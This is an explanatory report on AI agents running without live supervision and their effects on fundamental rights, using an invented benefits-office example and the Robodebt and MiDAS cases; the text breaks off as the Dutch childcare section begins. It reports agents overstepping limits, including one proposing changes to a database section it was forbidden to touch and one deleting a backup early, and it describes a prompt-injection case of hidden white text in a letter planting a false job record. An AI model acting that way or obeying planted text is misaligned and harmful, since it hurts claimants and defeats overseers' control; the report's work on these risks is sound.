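# AI systems that act without live human supervision, and their effects on fundamental rights

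## What it means for an AI system to act with no one watching

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking several actions through other software, without a person approving each step. Businesses use agents to answer customers, sort job applications, process invoices and write code. Some of this work affects fundamental rights, the basic legal protections, such as privacy, equal treatment and a fair hearing, that public authorities owe to everyone under their power. An agent may read a person's records, refuse a refund or close an account while nobody is watching. Much of the thinking about human control of machines developed around a simpler arrangement, in which the machine produced a score or recommendation and a clerk decided what to do with it.

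### What an AI agent does

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from AI systems that give answers to systems that act. A chatbot's text or a credit-scoring model's number changes nothing in the world until a person or another program uses it, whereas an agent acts on its own output.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes five traits of an AI agent. An agent divides a goal into smaller tasks and puts them in order. It uses outside tools such as databases, web browsers and payment systems, which the paper treats as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. It carries out the intermediate steps without waiting for approval of each. It changes things outside itself, for example by sending an email or executing a transaction. Finally, it checks the result of each action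 and may then retry, change course or pass the matter to a human.

In recruitment, a scoring model scores every CV, and a recruiter reads the list. An AI agent can open the applicant database, screen and rank the CVs, book interviews through a calendar program and draft the rejection emails. If the calendar has no free slot on Tuesday, the agent tries Wednesday. Each request the agent makes to other software is a tool call, and a run is everything from the event that starts the agent to its last action.

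The EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets rules for AI systems according to their risk, does not define the word "agent". Nannini and colleagues argue that it does not need to, because its general definition of an AI system already covers machines with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. They also note that, as of early 2026, the European Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents.

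How much an agent does alone is partly a design choice. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that developers can set the level separately from the system's ability. A very capable agent may have to ask the user before every action, while one that can only call a calculator may run in the background with no user involved.

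### Ways a person can be involved

People who discuss human control usually say that someone is "in the loop" or "on the loop", which describes the person's position but not what they contribute. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) instead propose a causal test of whether the system would produce its result if the person did nothing.

A person's involvement is constitutive if the result would not occur without it. Baum and Laux compare this to a gate. Suppose a program prepares a bank transfer and waits for a clerk to press "approve". If the clerk goes home early, no money moves. Now suppose the clerk instead has ten minutes to cancel the transfer before it goes through. Her involvement is now corrective, which they compare to a switch. She can stop or change the result, but if she goes home early, the money moves anyway. An established scale of automation places these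 two designs at adjacent levels, as slightly different amounts of machine authority. Baum and Laux regard the difference as one of kind, and for the account holder they are surely right, since the two designs have opposite outcomes whenever the staff are busy, ill or asleep.

Corrective involvement takes three forms, depending on when the person can act.

In synchronous oversight, a person watches the system as it works and can step in at once. For example, an operator might follow a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard, ready to halt one.

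In asynchronous oversight, a person reviews the system's actions afterwards, using logs, samples or audits. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. The tutors supervised a chat assistant that 159 statistics students used for their exercises. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and recorded what the assistant had done badly. By then, students had already read any wrong explanations, so the tutors' comments could improve only later answers.

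In anticipatory oversight, a person decides in advance what the system may do and when it must stop and ask. Baum and colleagues imagine a secretary agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for a research leader. She can tell it beforehand which requests it may decline and which it must bring to her. Baum and colleagues think agents will need this form of control because checking every item would cancel the benefit of delegating.

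Oversight can be delayed and still be synchronous. If a reviewer checks a day's decisions in one batch before any of them takes effect, Baum and Laux count this as synchronous, with some latency, because she can still stop a bad one. An unattended system runs without synchronous oversight. It may have strict limits, and somebody may read its logs the next morning, but nobody can stop a harmful email before it is sent. A system can also be unattended for only some of its tasks. For example, an agent may search customer files unattended but wait for a person's approval before it pays anyone.

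Constitutive involvement corresponds to a human in the loop, and corrective involvement to a human on the loop. The taxonomy has no category for "out of the loop", which in ordinary speech often means that nobody is watching. On Baum and Laux's account, a system still has a human on the loop if someone audits its logs every week. Only a system that nobody can correct before, during or between runs would strictly have humans out of the loop. A company can therefore truthfully claim to have a human on the loop even when that person will not learn of a mistake until a week later.

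An approval gate does not guarantee oversight either. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything is not supervising the system, even though the process requires their approval. Baum and Laux use the term "human overseer" only for someone whom the organisation has prepared for the task and who can monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Whether people do this in practice is an empirical question.

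### Fundamental rights and who owes them

A fundamental right is a legal claim that a person holds against public authorities and that ordinary legislation must respect. The two main texts in Europe are the European Convention on Human Rights and the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. The Convention, a 1950 treaty, binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, and individuals can bring complaints under it to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The Charter, which became binding in 2009, applies to EU institutions, and to EU countries when they implement EU law. The two texts share many rights, including private life, free expression and a fair trial, and the Charter adds a separate right to the protection of personal data.

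A few rights, such as freedom from torture, permit no exceptions. Most can be restricted, and courts have a settled way of examining restrictions. Suppose a benefits office lets an agent search claimants' bank records and suspend payments when it finds a suspicious pattern. The office needs a legal basis, which means a law that permits the measure and is clear enough for people to foresee its effects. It also needs a legitimate aim, and preventing fraud would qualify. The measure must be necessary, which means that it helps achieve the aim and that no milder measure would work equally well. The office might struggle to show this, since it could have written to the claimant before stopping the money. Finally, the measure must be proportionate in the narrow sense, which means that the harm to claimants must not outweigh the public gain. The Charter also forbids any restriction that destroys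 the essence of a right, however good the reason. The Strasbourg court assesses necessity and proportionality together, asking whether a restriction is "necessary in a democratic society", and leaves national authorities some room for judgement.

This test applies to the authority and its measure, so the authority has to justify the suspension whether an official or software carried it out.

As a rule, neither the Convention nor the Charter directly binds private companies such as banks, landlords or online platforms. Most of the protection people have against them comes from legislation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, turns the right to data protection into duties for any organisation that handles personal data. EU equality directives forbid employers to discriminate, and the AI Act places duties on companies that build or use certain AI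 systems. The Strasbourg court has long held that states must sometimes protect people from one another, so the absence of a law can itself breach the Convention. The EU's Court of Justice has gone further for some Charter rights. In *Egenberger* (2018), it held that a job applicant could invoke the Charter's ban on religious discrimination directly against a private employer. Still, a complaint against a company will usually depend on whether the wording of a statute covers what the agent did.

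The AI Act and the GDPR assign duties by role. Under the AI Act, the provider develops an AI system and places it on the market, and the deployer uses the system under its own authority. Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. If a software firm sells a customer-service agent to an electricity supplier, the firm is the provider and the supplier is the deployer, and normally also the controller of its customers' data. If the firm built the agent on another company's general-purpose model, that company has separate obligations, as Nannini and colleagues point out.

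An affected person is anyone whose rights or interests the system's actions touch. This includes both the customer who writes to the supplier and the neighbour she names in her complaint, even though he has never used the agent and may not know it exists.

### How often agents run unattended

Some AI agents run unattended for long periods, mostly in software work, but usage data from 2026 suggest that people still start and follow most of what agents do.

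The longest reported run times come from companies describing their own use of agents. In Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, an executive of the marketing agency Monks said that some of its coding agents had worked for 36 to 48 hours. Most of that work was on the agency's own software, where a mistake is unlikely to affect outsiders. Developers now also sell or document agents meant to stay on permanently. Anthropic's guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and decide when to act. Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses* lists several such products from large firms but describes adoption as still at an early stage.

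OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the rate at which agents complete research tasks unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that in October each OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, eleven times the level of May. A workday here means eight hours of continuous running, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Each researcher therefore had about 46 hours of agent work a day, which requires several agents running at once, and no one could follow all of it closely. However, this figure is a total and doesn't show how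 long any single run lasted. It also comes from a company that builds agents, about staff who are unusually good at using them.

Outside the laboratories, agents seem to work alone for shorter periods. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. Only the longest stretches grew, with the top one in a thousand rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortening somewhat. These times don't show whether the user was present. A better indication is how often users let the agent act without any manual approval, which newer users did in roughly 20% of sessions and users with about 750 sessions behind them did in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about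 9% of stretches compared with 5% for newer users, so at least some of them were watching.

These durations are much shorter than the task lengths often cited in discussions of AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That figure measures how hard a task is by how long a person needs, and the model may finish much sooner.

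Anthropic also examined 998,481 single tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Nearly half concerned software engineering. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the company treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Anthropic could not join the calls into complete runs or reliably tell tests from real use.

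Heffernan's *Industrialising Intelligence* cites the investment firm Menlo Ventures for the claim that agents now generate about seven times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, as people do on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Menlo has a stake in OpenRouter, and token volume greatly overstates agents' activity because they reread the same material so often. A large volume of text also does not mean that nobody was supervising.

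*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026), written with Ara Kharazian for the corporate-card company Ramp, examines which days businesses use AI. Agents that worked around the clock would spread their tokens evenly over the week, so Sunday's share would approach one seventh, or 14%. It was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and fell to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The data are better evidence that employees start this use than that they supervise it. They cover only Ramp's customers, and they don't distinguish an agent that someone watches throughout from one that someone starts in the morning and ignores until lunch.

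## How an unattended run reaches a person, step by step

Even a short run can affect someone, since an agent can stop a family's income within a minute. The mistake behind a harmful action often occurs several steps earlier.

In this invented example, a benefits office uses an agent to check 2,000 claims every night while the staff are at home. Each claim is a separate run of 12 steps. The agent opens the claim, reads the office's instructions and plans the check. It then reads the claimant's file, its own notes from earlier checks, payroll records from employers and any documents the claimant has uploaded. It compares the household's income with the amount on file and has a second agent recalculate the entitlement. Finally, it writes a note on the case, sets the payment to "continue" or "suspend", and sends the claimant a letter.

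| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | The nightly schedule | A claim number and the start of a run |
| Reading of the goal | The office's written instructions | The task as the agent interprets it |
| Plan | The task and the list of available tools | An order of steps |
| Retrieval | The claim file, earlier notes, payroll records, documents | A picture of the household's income |
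| Tool calls | That picture and the office's rules | A case note, a payment status, a letter |
| Hand-over | Questions and results for other software | A new entitlement figure, an instruction to the bank |
| Effect on a person | The letter, and the payment or its absence | Anything from no change to missed rent |

### What fails at each stage

A time of day, an incoming email or an alert from another program can trigger a run. Agents can also start work on their own initiative, according to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD). A faulty trigger may start a run on the wrong claim, and every later step can then work correctly on a task that should never have begun.

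Next, the agent has to interpret its instructions, which can be an ordinary sentence rather than the detailed steps a traditional program needs. The UK Information Commissioner's Office warns in *Data protection and privacy risks* that this leaves room for misinterpretation. Suppose the benefits office tells its agent to suspend payments when income has "changed significantly". The office means a lasting rise, but the agent treats one week of overtime as enough. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from a database task. When asked for "churned users", meaning customers who have left, an agent listed everyone who had not logged in for 30 days and ignored the company's own definition.

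A plan can contain the right steps in the wrong order. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent deleted a backup before it finished transferring the data. The benefits agent could likewise suspend a payment before opening the payslip that explains the change. Plans also vary between runs. The AEPD points out that a slow reply from another service can lead an agent to take different steps, so the same claim might pass tonight and fail tomorrow.

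Retrieval can go wrong even when every database is working. The agent may find the salary of someone with the same name, or a job that the claimant left in March. The AEPD describes a badly written query that returns incomplete data, which the agent treats as complete and uses for all its later conclusions. If the agent recorded the wrong employer in an earlier run, it may treat its own note as evidence every time it checks that household. The ICO expects one wrong entry in an agent's memory to affect many decisions.

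Documents can also contain planted instructions. Suppose a claimant's former partner sends the office a letter with a line in white text on a white background, telling the agent to record that the claimant has a new job. A language model receives documents and instructions as the same kind of input, so it may act on the line instead of treating it as part of the letter's content. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

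Retrieving records affects people even when nothing goes wrong. Each night the agent reads the payroll records of 2,000 households, most of which have done nothing to prompt a check. It may also read about employers, landlords and children who appear in the documents. The office has to justify this intrusion into private life whether or not the agent suspends anyone.

A tool call may fail without an error message, and the agent may carry on as if the call had succeeded. Permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do. The benefits agent needs to read payroll records and set a payment status, but if its login also allows it to delete files, it can delete them by mistake.

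An uncertain finding can be treated as certain once one agent hands it to another. The benefits agent might find a "possible match" with a new employer and pass only the salary to the second agent, which then calculates an entitlement of zero. The payments service receives the word "suspend", with no indication that the match was uncertain. The ICO uses the term "cascading hallucinations" for plausible but false information that spreads this way between agents, tools and databases.

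Over a long run, an agent may also stop following its instructions. Wang and colleagues describe an agent whose user had told it never to touch the payments section of a database. Much later, during a clean-up, it proposed a change there, although the instruction was still in its working text. Sometimes the instruction disappears. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, explains that agents often compress earlier text to save space. They keep what seems relevant to the task, and a prohibition may not seem relevant until the agent is about to break it. The benefits office limits this danger by using a fresh run of 12 steps for each claim. If it put all 2,000 claims into one run, an instruction from the first claim might be gone by the last.

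### How small error rates add up

Suppose each of the 12 steps succeeds 99.5% of the time, and an error in one step has no bearing on the others. The chance that all 12 succeed is 0.995 multiplied by itself 12 times, or about 94.2%. The remaining 5.8% of runs contain at least one error, which comes to about 117 runs a night. For a run of n steps, each with reliability p:

share of faulty runs = 1 − pⁿ

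Even with 99.9% reliability per step, about 24 runs a night would contain an error.

Not every error stops a payment. Suppose a quarter of the faulty runs do, which makes about 29 wrongful suspensions a night. The office discovers the problem after 14 nights, when households that have missed a payment start to phone. By then the agent has wrongly suspended about 409 households. More generally:

people harmed = actions per day × share of actions that are harmful × detection delay in days

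Each completed check counts here as one action, so the calculation is 2,000 × 0.0146 × 14.

The number of households affected depends as much on the detection delay as on the error rate, and the delay may be easier to change. If the office discovered the fault after one night, only 29 households would be affected. To keep the number that low over 14 nights through accuracy alone, the office would need each step to be about 99.965% reliable. Unattended running tends to lengthen the delay. The ICO warns that, with less oversight, harms may persist for longer before anyone notices and corrects them.

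A longer delay also means that each household waits longer. Suppose the office restores every payment on the day it discovers the fault. If that takes 14 nights, the affected households' payments will have been wrongly suspended for about 3,100 days in total. If it takes 28 nights, the number of households doubles to about 817, but the total time nearly quadruples to about 11,900 days.

### How far to trust the numbers

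Chen and colleagues call independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". There is good evidence that errors within a run are related. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which an agent's earlier mistakes lead it to make more. A manual review of failed runs found similar patterns in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 33% on the simulated shopping site WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. Deciding which steps were wrong is partly subjective, so these figures are rough.

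When errors cluster, the number of faulty runs may fall or stay the same. The benefits agent takes 24,000 steps a night, so an average error rate of 0.5% produces 120 errors. If the errors are independent, they fall in about 117 different runs. If they come in groups of three, they affect only 40 runs, but each of those runs is in a worse state. If 0.5% is instead the error rate only before a run's first error, the original 5.8% of runs are still faulty, because further errors in the same run do not change the count.

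The estimate would be too low if the agent became less reliable as a run went on. If it were 99.5% reliable on each of the first six steps and 98% reliable on each of the last six, about 14% of runs would be faulty, or 281 a night.

Wang and colleagues tested agents on progressively longer tasks. Success held up fairly well at first and then collapsed, at a different length for each kind of task, whereas the formula predicts a much more gradual decline. If the benefits office doubled the number of steps to 24, the formula predicts that faulty runs would rise from 5.8% to 11.3%, but these results suggest the real increase could be much smaller or much larger. Newer models have overtaken the two used in the main comparison, GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet, so the collapse probably now happens on longer tasks.

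But better models do not necessarily make every run dependable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released over 24 months on whether the agents gave consistent results, coped with small changes and could tell when they were likely to fail. These measures improved only slightly, even though the models became considerably more capable. Chen and colleagues also discuss Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong and rarely recovered. An office that tested its agent on 50 claims could easily see only the good runs.

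Errors can also be related across runs, and this matters more for the people affected. All 2,000 checks depend on the same instructions, model and payroll data. A wrong date format in the payroll feed could make no difference for weeks and then cause the agent to suspend everyone on a single night, which would be obvious by morning. An average of 29 wrongful suspensions a night could therefore mean that the agent wrongly suspends all 2,000 people on about one night in 68 and none on the others.

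A shared error that affects only a small group is harder to notice. If the agent always misreads the payslips of people who work for two employers, it will suspend payments to the same kind of household every night while the overall figures look normal. The 5.8% average then doesn't reflect the risk to people with two jobs, nearly all of whom may lose their payments. The AEPD warns that interacting agents can repeat a biased decision thousands of times before anyone detects it.

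Agents and the software around them also catch some errors, which the formula ignores. The benefits agent might flag a salary of €40,000 a week as implausible and run the query again. Chen and colleagues report that in a healthcare system with AI agents arranged in tiers, like nurses, physicians and specialists, the lower tiers absorbed up to 24% of individual agents' errors. If the benefits office caught the same share of its wrongful suspensions, the total over 14 nights would fall from 409 to about 310. But 24% was the best result in a different field, and a second agent that reads the same wrong payroll record will probably agree with the first.

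The formula also assumes that each harmful action affects a new household. This is reasonable if the office works through a long list of claims. If it checks the same 2,000 claims every night, a wrong payroll record will harm the same households repeatedly, and fewer households in total.

Finally, counting people gives every harm the same weight, though one household may have savings while another has no money for food by Friday. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still score well. The weights are also a judgement, and a claimant might choose different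 ones from the office. The other 88 faulty runs a night may cause harm too. Some may overpay a household that must later return the money, or send a letter about domestic violence to an old address.

### Why reversibility matters more than speed

Speed matters because it raises the number of actions. If the benefits agent checked 200 claims a night instead of 2,000, it would wrongly suspend benefits for about 41 households in 14 nights, but each of those households would be as badly off as before. If the agent kept its full speed but suspensions took effect only after three weeks, the office could discover the fault on the fourteenth night and cancel all 409 suspensions before anyone missed a payment. Households could still pay their rent, although the letters would already have frightened people.

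*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's internal state from the changes it has made in the world. A developer can always return the agent to an earlier point just by cutting back the text it is working from, but whether anyone can reverse the changes in the world depends on the actions that caused them.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three conditions for exact restoration: someone has recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting can already restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The benefits office can meet the first two by saving the old payment status and giving the agent permission to restore it. The third fails as soon as the claimant opens the letter or the bank skips a payment. If the letter went to the wrong address and a stranger read it, a backup cannot reverse the disclosure.

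Preparation for reversing an action has to come before the action, which may destroy the information needed to reverse it. For example, nobody can reconstruct a deleted database from the command that deleted it. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a design in which each tool saves whatever a reversal will need before it acts, and keeps a separate script for undoing the action. *CoAgent* treats external emails and payments as impossible to reverse.

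Other actions allow compensation but not restoration. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notice. The recipient has still read the notice and may have acted on it. A refund likewise returns the money but doesn't undo the effects of going weeks without it. In the benefits example, restoration is possible only early on. On the first morning, the office can change "suspend" back to "continue". Two weeks later, it can pay the arrears but can't undo an overdraft charge or an argument with the landlord.

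Undoing an agent's changes can itself do damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happened when an agent edited a file, a second writer then changed it, and a program restored the original. The restored file matched the saved copy, but the second writer's work was gone. If the benefits office restored all its files to how they were two weeks earlier, it would also delete every new address and birth that caseworkers had entered since.

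Waghmare and Sufi also drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use. They placed 333 in the lowest class, which covers calls that only read. Of the other 203, they placed 115 in the highest class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These ratings are uncertain, because when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 matched the draft and most of the rest received a higher class. The figures also don't measure how often agents use each tool. But they illustrate why counting harmless steps can mislead. Nine of the benefits agent's 12 steps only read, plan or calculate, yet the household's problem comes from the last two.

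### When no step looks like a decision

A claimant who loses her payment will want to know who decided to stop it. Suppose the payroll search returned two people with her name, and the first agent chose the one with the higher salary and correctly reported that this salary differed from the amount on file. The second agent correctly calculated that someone with that income was entitled to nothing. The benefits agent followed the office's rule and set the payment to "suspend", and the payments service left her out of that week's transfers.

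The only mistake was the choice between two people with the same name, which looked like a clerical matter. Nobody considered whether this woman should lose her income. The closest thing to a decision about benefits was the office's rule on zero entitlement, which a manager may have approved months earlier without any particular claimant in mind.

In other cases, even the final action looks harmless. An agent might ask a claimant for another payslip, mark her file as incomplete and move it to the back of the queue, then do the same a week later. It never refuses the claim, but after the third request she may give up. An agent can also harm someone without assessing them. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that can send emails and so put confidential personal data at risk, a risk that falls outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

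This makes supervision harder. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of a three-day workshop with 30 experts, notes that a supervisor may see only the final output when the relevant event took place in an earlier tool call, search or delegated task. Another company may hold the records of that event. In the benefits example, the supervisor would see a suspended claim with an income above the limit, as in a correct suspension.

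For this reason, an organisation that asks only which decisions its agent makes will miss many of the ways it affects people. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers begin by listing all the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. For the benefits agent, the affected persons would include the landlord whose bank details appear in an uploaded tenancy agreement and the namesake whose salary ended up in someone else's file.

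## Which rights are at stake, shown by earlier automated systems

The wrongful suspensions at the invented benefits office have real precedents. During the 2010s, authorities in Australia, the US state of Michigan and the Netherlands used software to look for overpaid or fraudulent benefit claims, and each wrongly pursued at least tens of thousands of people. Australia's program applied one calculation to everybody, Michigan's followed fixed rules, and the Dutch one ranked applications for officials to check. None of these systems was an AI agent, since none could plan its own steps or choose its own tools. But courts, auditors and public inquiries have examined them for years, and their findings show in detail how large-scale automation affects people's rights.

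### Robodebt: social security, property and dignity

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, used a method that became known as income averaging. As the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) explains, the government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what she had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits. If the average was higher, the program treated the difference as a possible overpayment.

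Suppose a woman works from July, when the Australian tax year begins, until December and earns A$26,000. In January she stops work to study, and for the next 13 fortnights she claims a student benefit and correctly reports no income. Averaging her wages over all 26 fortnights of the tax year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount each time she reported no income. Suppose also, to keep the sums simple, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$400. The calculation then cuts her entitlement by A$300 a fortnight and produces a debt of 13 × A$300, or A$3,900, although she owes nothing.

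Deanna Amato, whose 2019 test case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had been in much the same position. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* describes her evidence and the data that Peter Whiteford analysed for the royal commission into the scheme. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and hardly any recipients did. Among recipients with earnings, income was stable over the year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and 5% to 10% of those on parenting payments. More than 80% of those whose income varied had periods when it was over A$200 a fortnight above or below their average.

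Robodebt also reversed the burden of proof, which normally falls on the authority claiming a debt. People had to explain the difference between the two income figures, and if they did not provide enough information, the government recorded a debt. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone might have needed payslips from a café job that ended five years earlier. Anyone who had moved house and missed the letter could end up with a debt for not replying. The government then collected the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

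The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The claims averaged about A$4,070 per person and the recoveries about A$1,970, which is a lot for someone living on benefits.

The EU Charter recognises an entitlement to social security, and both the Charter and the European Convention protect property. The European Court of Human Rights can treat a benefit granted by law as a possession, so an authority that wrongly takes it back may also violate the right to property. Australia has no national charter of rights, and the people affected relied on ordinary legal claims such as negligence and unjust enrichment. In Europe, the Australian scheme would have failed the first step of the test for restricting a right, because it had no legal basis. Testing the software for bugs would not have revealed this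 problem, because its arithmetic was correct.

The Federal Court quotes the royal commission's finding that government lawyers had raised doubts in late 2014 about whether averaging complied with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging or the legal risk, and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Tribunals later rejected income averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme continued.

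The commission reported in July 2023. Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted its description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" that made many people feel like criminals. Dignity was at stake because the government treated people as suspects based on a calculation it had no reason to trust. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The Federal Court also refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a clear way to challenge automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms behind them, and a body with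 the power to audit them.

Compensation is still under way. The government refunded or cancelled the debts and in 2022 distributed about A$112 million under a first settlement. The commission then made public documents that supported a new allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people registered for a share, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

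Claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for most people who lost money, and A$1,000 for others who can show that a debt harmed them. An individual assessment can pay much more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Some bereaved partners and relatives can also claim if a debt contributed to the death and the loss made them ill. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, gives March 2027 as the expected end of the fixed payments. Individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

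### MiDAS: a fair hearing

A person accused of fraud should learn what the accusation is and have a chance to answer it before an impartial decision-maker. The European Convention protects this as part of the right to a fair hearing, and the US Constitution protects it as due process. Michigan used software to accuse people of fraud, decide their cases and start collecting money from them.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. It replaced a 30-year-old computer system, and the agency hoped to save the cost of more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software flagged a claim, generated a questionnaire, decided whether the claimant had committed fraud, issued a notice of its finding and began collection. A human could,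 but did not have to, take over any of these stages except the creation of the questionnaire.

MiDAS decided cases with logic trees, fixed sequences of questions in which each answer determines the next step. According to the summary in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), MiDAS found fraud if a claimant did not return the questionnaire or gave certain multiple-choice answers. Fraud means deliberate deception, but a person might leave a form unanswered because she is ill or never received it. According to Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, the notices also made it easy to admit fraud by accident, some findings relied on missing or corrupt data, and MiDAS accused some people who had never received unemployment benefits.

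Published error rates differ because they measure different things. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives the best-known figure, 93%, from an early review of only some of the 53,633 cases the system flagged as fraud. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives 92%, because only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so this rate could be too high for the accused as a whole. The most useful figure is 85%, which Charette takes from a fuller review of 40,195 cases decided by software alone. This means about 34,000 wrong findings in just under two years.

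The same review covered 22,589 cases in which a human had played some part. Of the fraud findings in those cases, 44% were wrong, which is about half the rate for software alone but still very bad. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not show how many errors the staff prevented.

Michigan charged a penalty of 400% of the amount in question, the highest rate in the country. Someone accused of obtaining $2,000 by fraud would owe $8,000 on top of the original $2,000. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds and refer people for prosecution if they did not pay. Its income from these cases rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost homes and cars, went bankrupt and were still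 failing credit checks years later. A fraud record also made it harder for people to find work and stop claiming benefits.

The chance to appeal did not make up for the missing hearing. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. When lawyers challenged findings, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations. The agency defended the system despite internal warnings and stopped automatic fraud findings only in late summer 2015, as it faced a federal lawsuit and growing pressure from the federal government.

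The litigation lasted much longer than the system. In one federal case, an appeals court ruled in 2019 that due process claims could proceed, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later recounted. But in 2023 the same appeals court cleared the agency's supervisors because the remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures broke any clearly established law. According to *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023), the judges were divided and sharply criticised the system. People's rights may therefore be violated without any individual official being held liable.

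A class action in Michigan's own courts was more successful, but only for a small group. The State of Michigan (2022) explains that the state's supreme court limited the case in 2019 to people from whom the agency had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015. MiDAS had been running for about 17 months by that date. In 2022 the court allowed the group to seek damages under the state constitution, and the parties settled for $20 million. A judge approved the settlement in January 2024 for about 3,000 people, out of the roughly 40,000 whom Carr counts as wrongly accused. The state had already refunded money to others, but refunds do not compensate people for further losses, such as a foreclosed house.

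### The Dutch childcare benefits case: equality

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents, even though people were involved throughout. The Dutch state helps about 583,000 households with childcare costs. It pays parents in advance and checks their entitlement later, so an error can leave a family with a large sum to repay. The tax authority's benefits department used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should check. Officials, legislation and courts caused a large part of the harm, although many accounts blame the model for the whole scandal.

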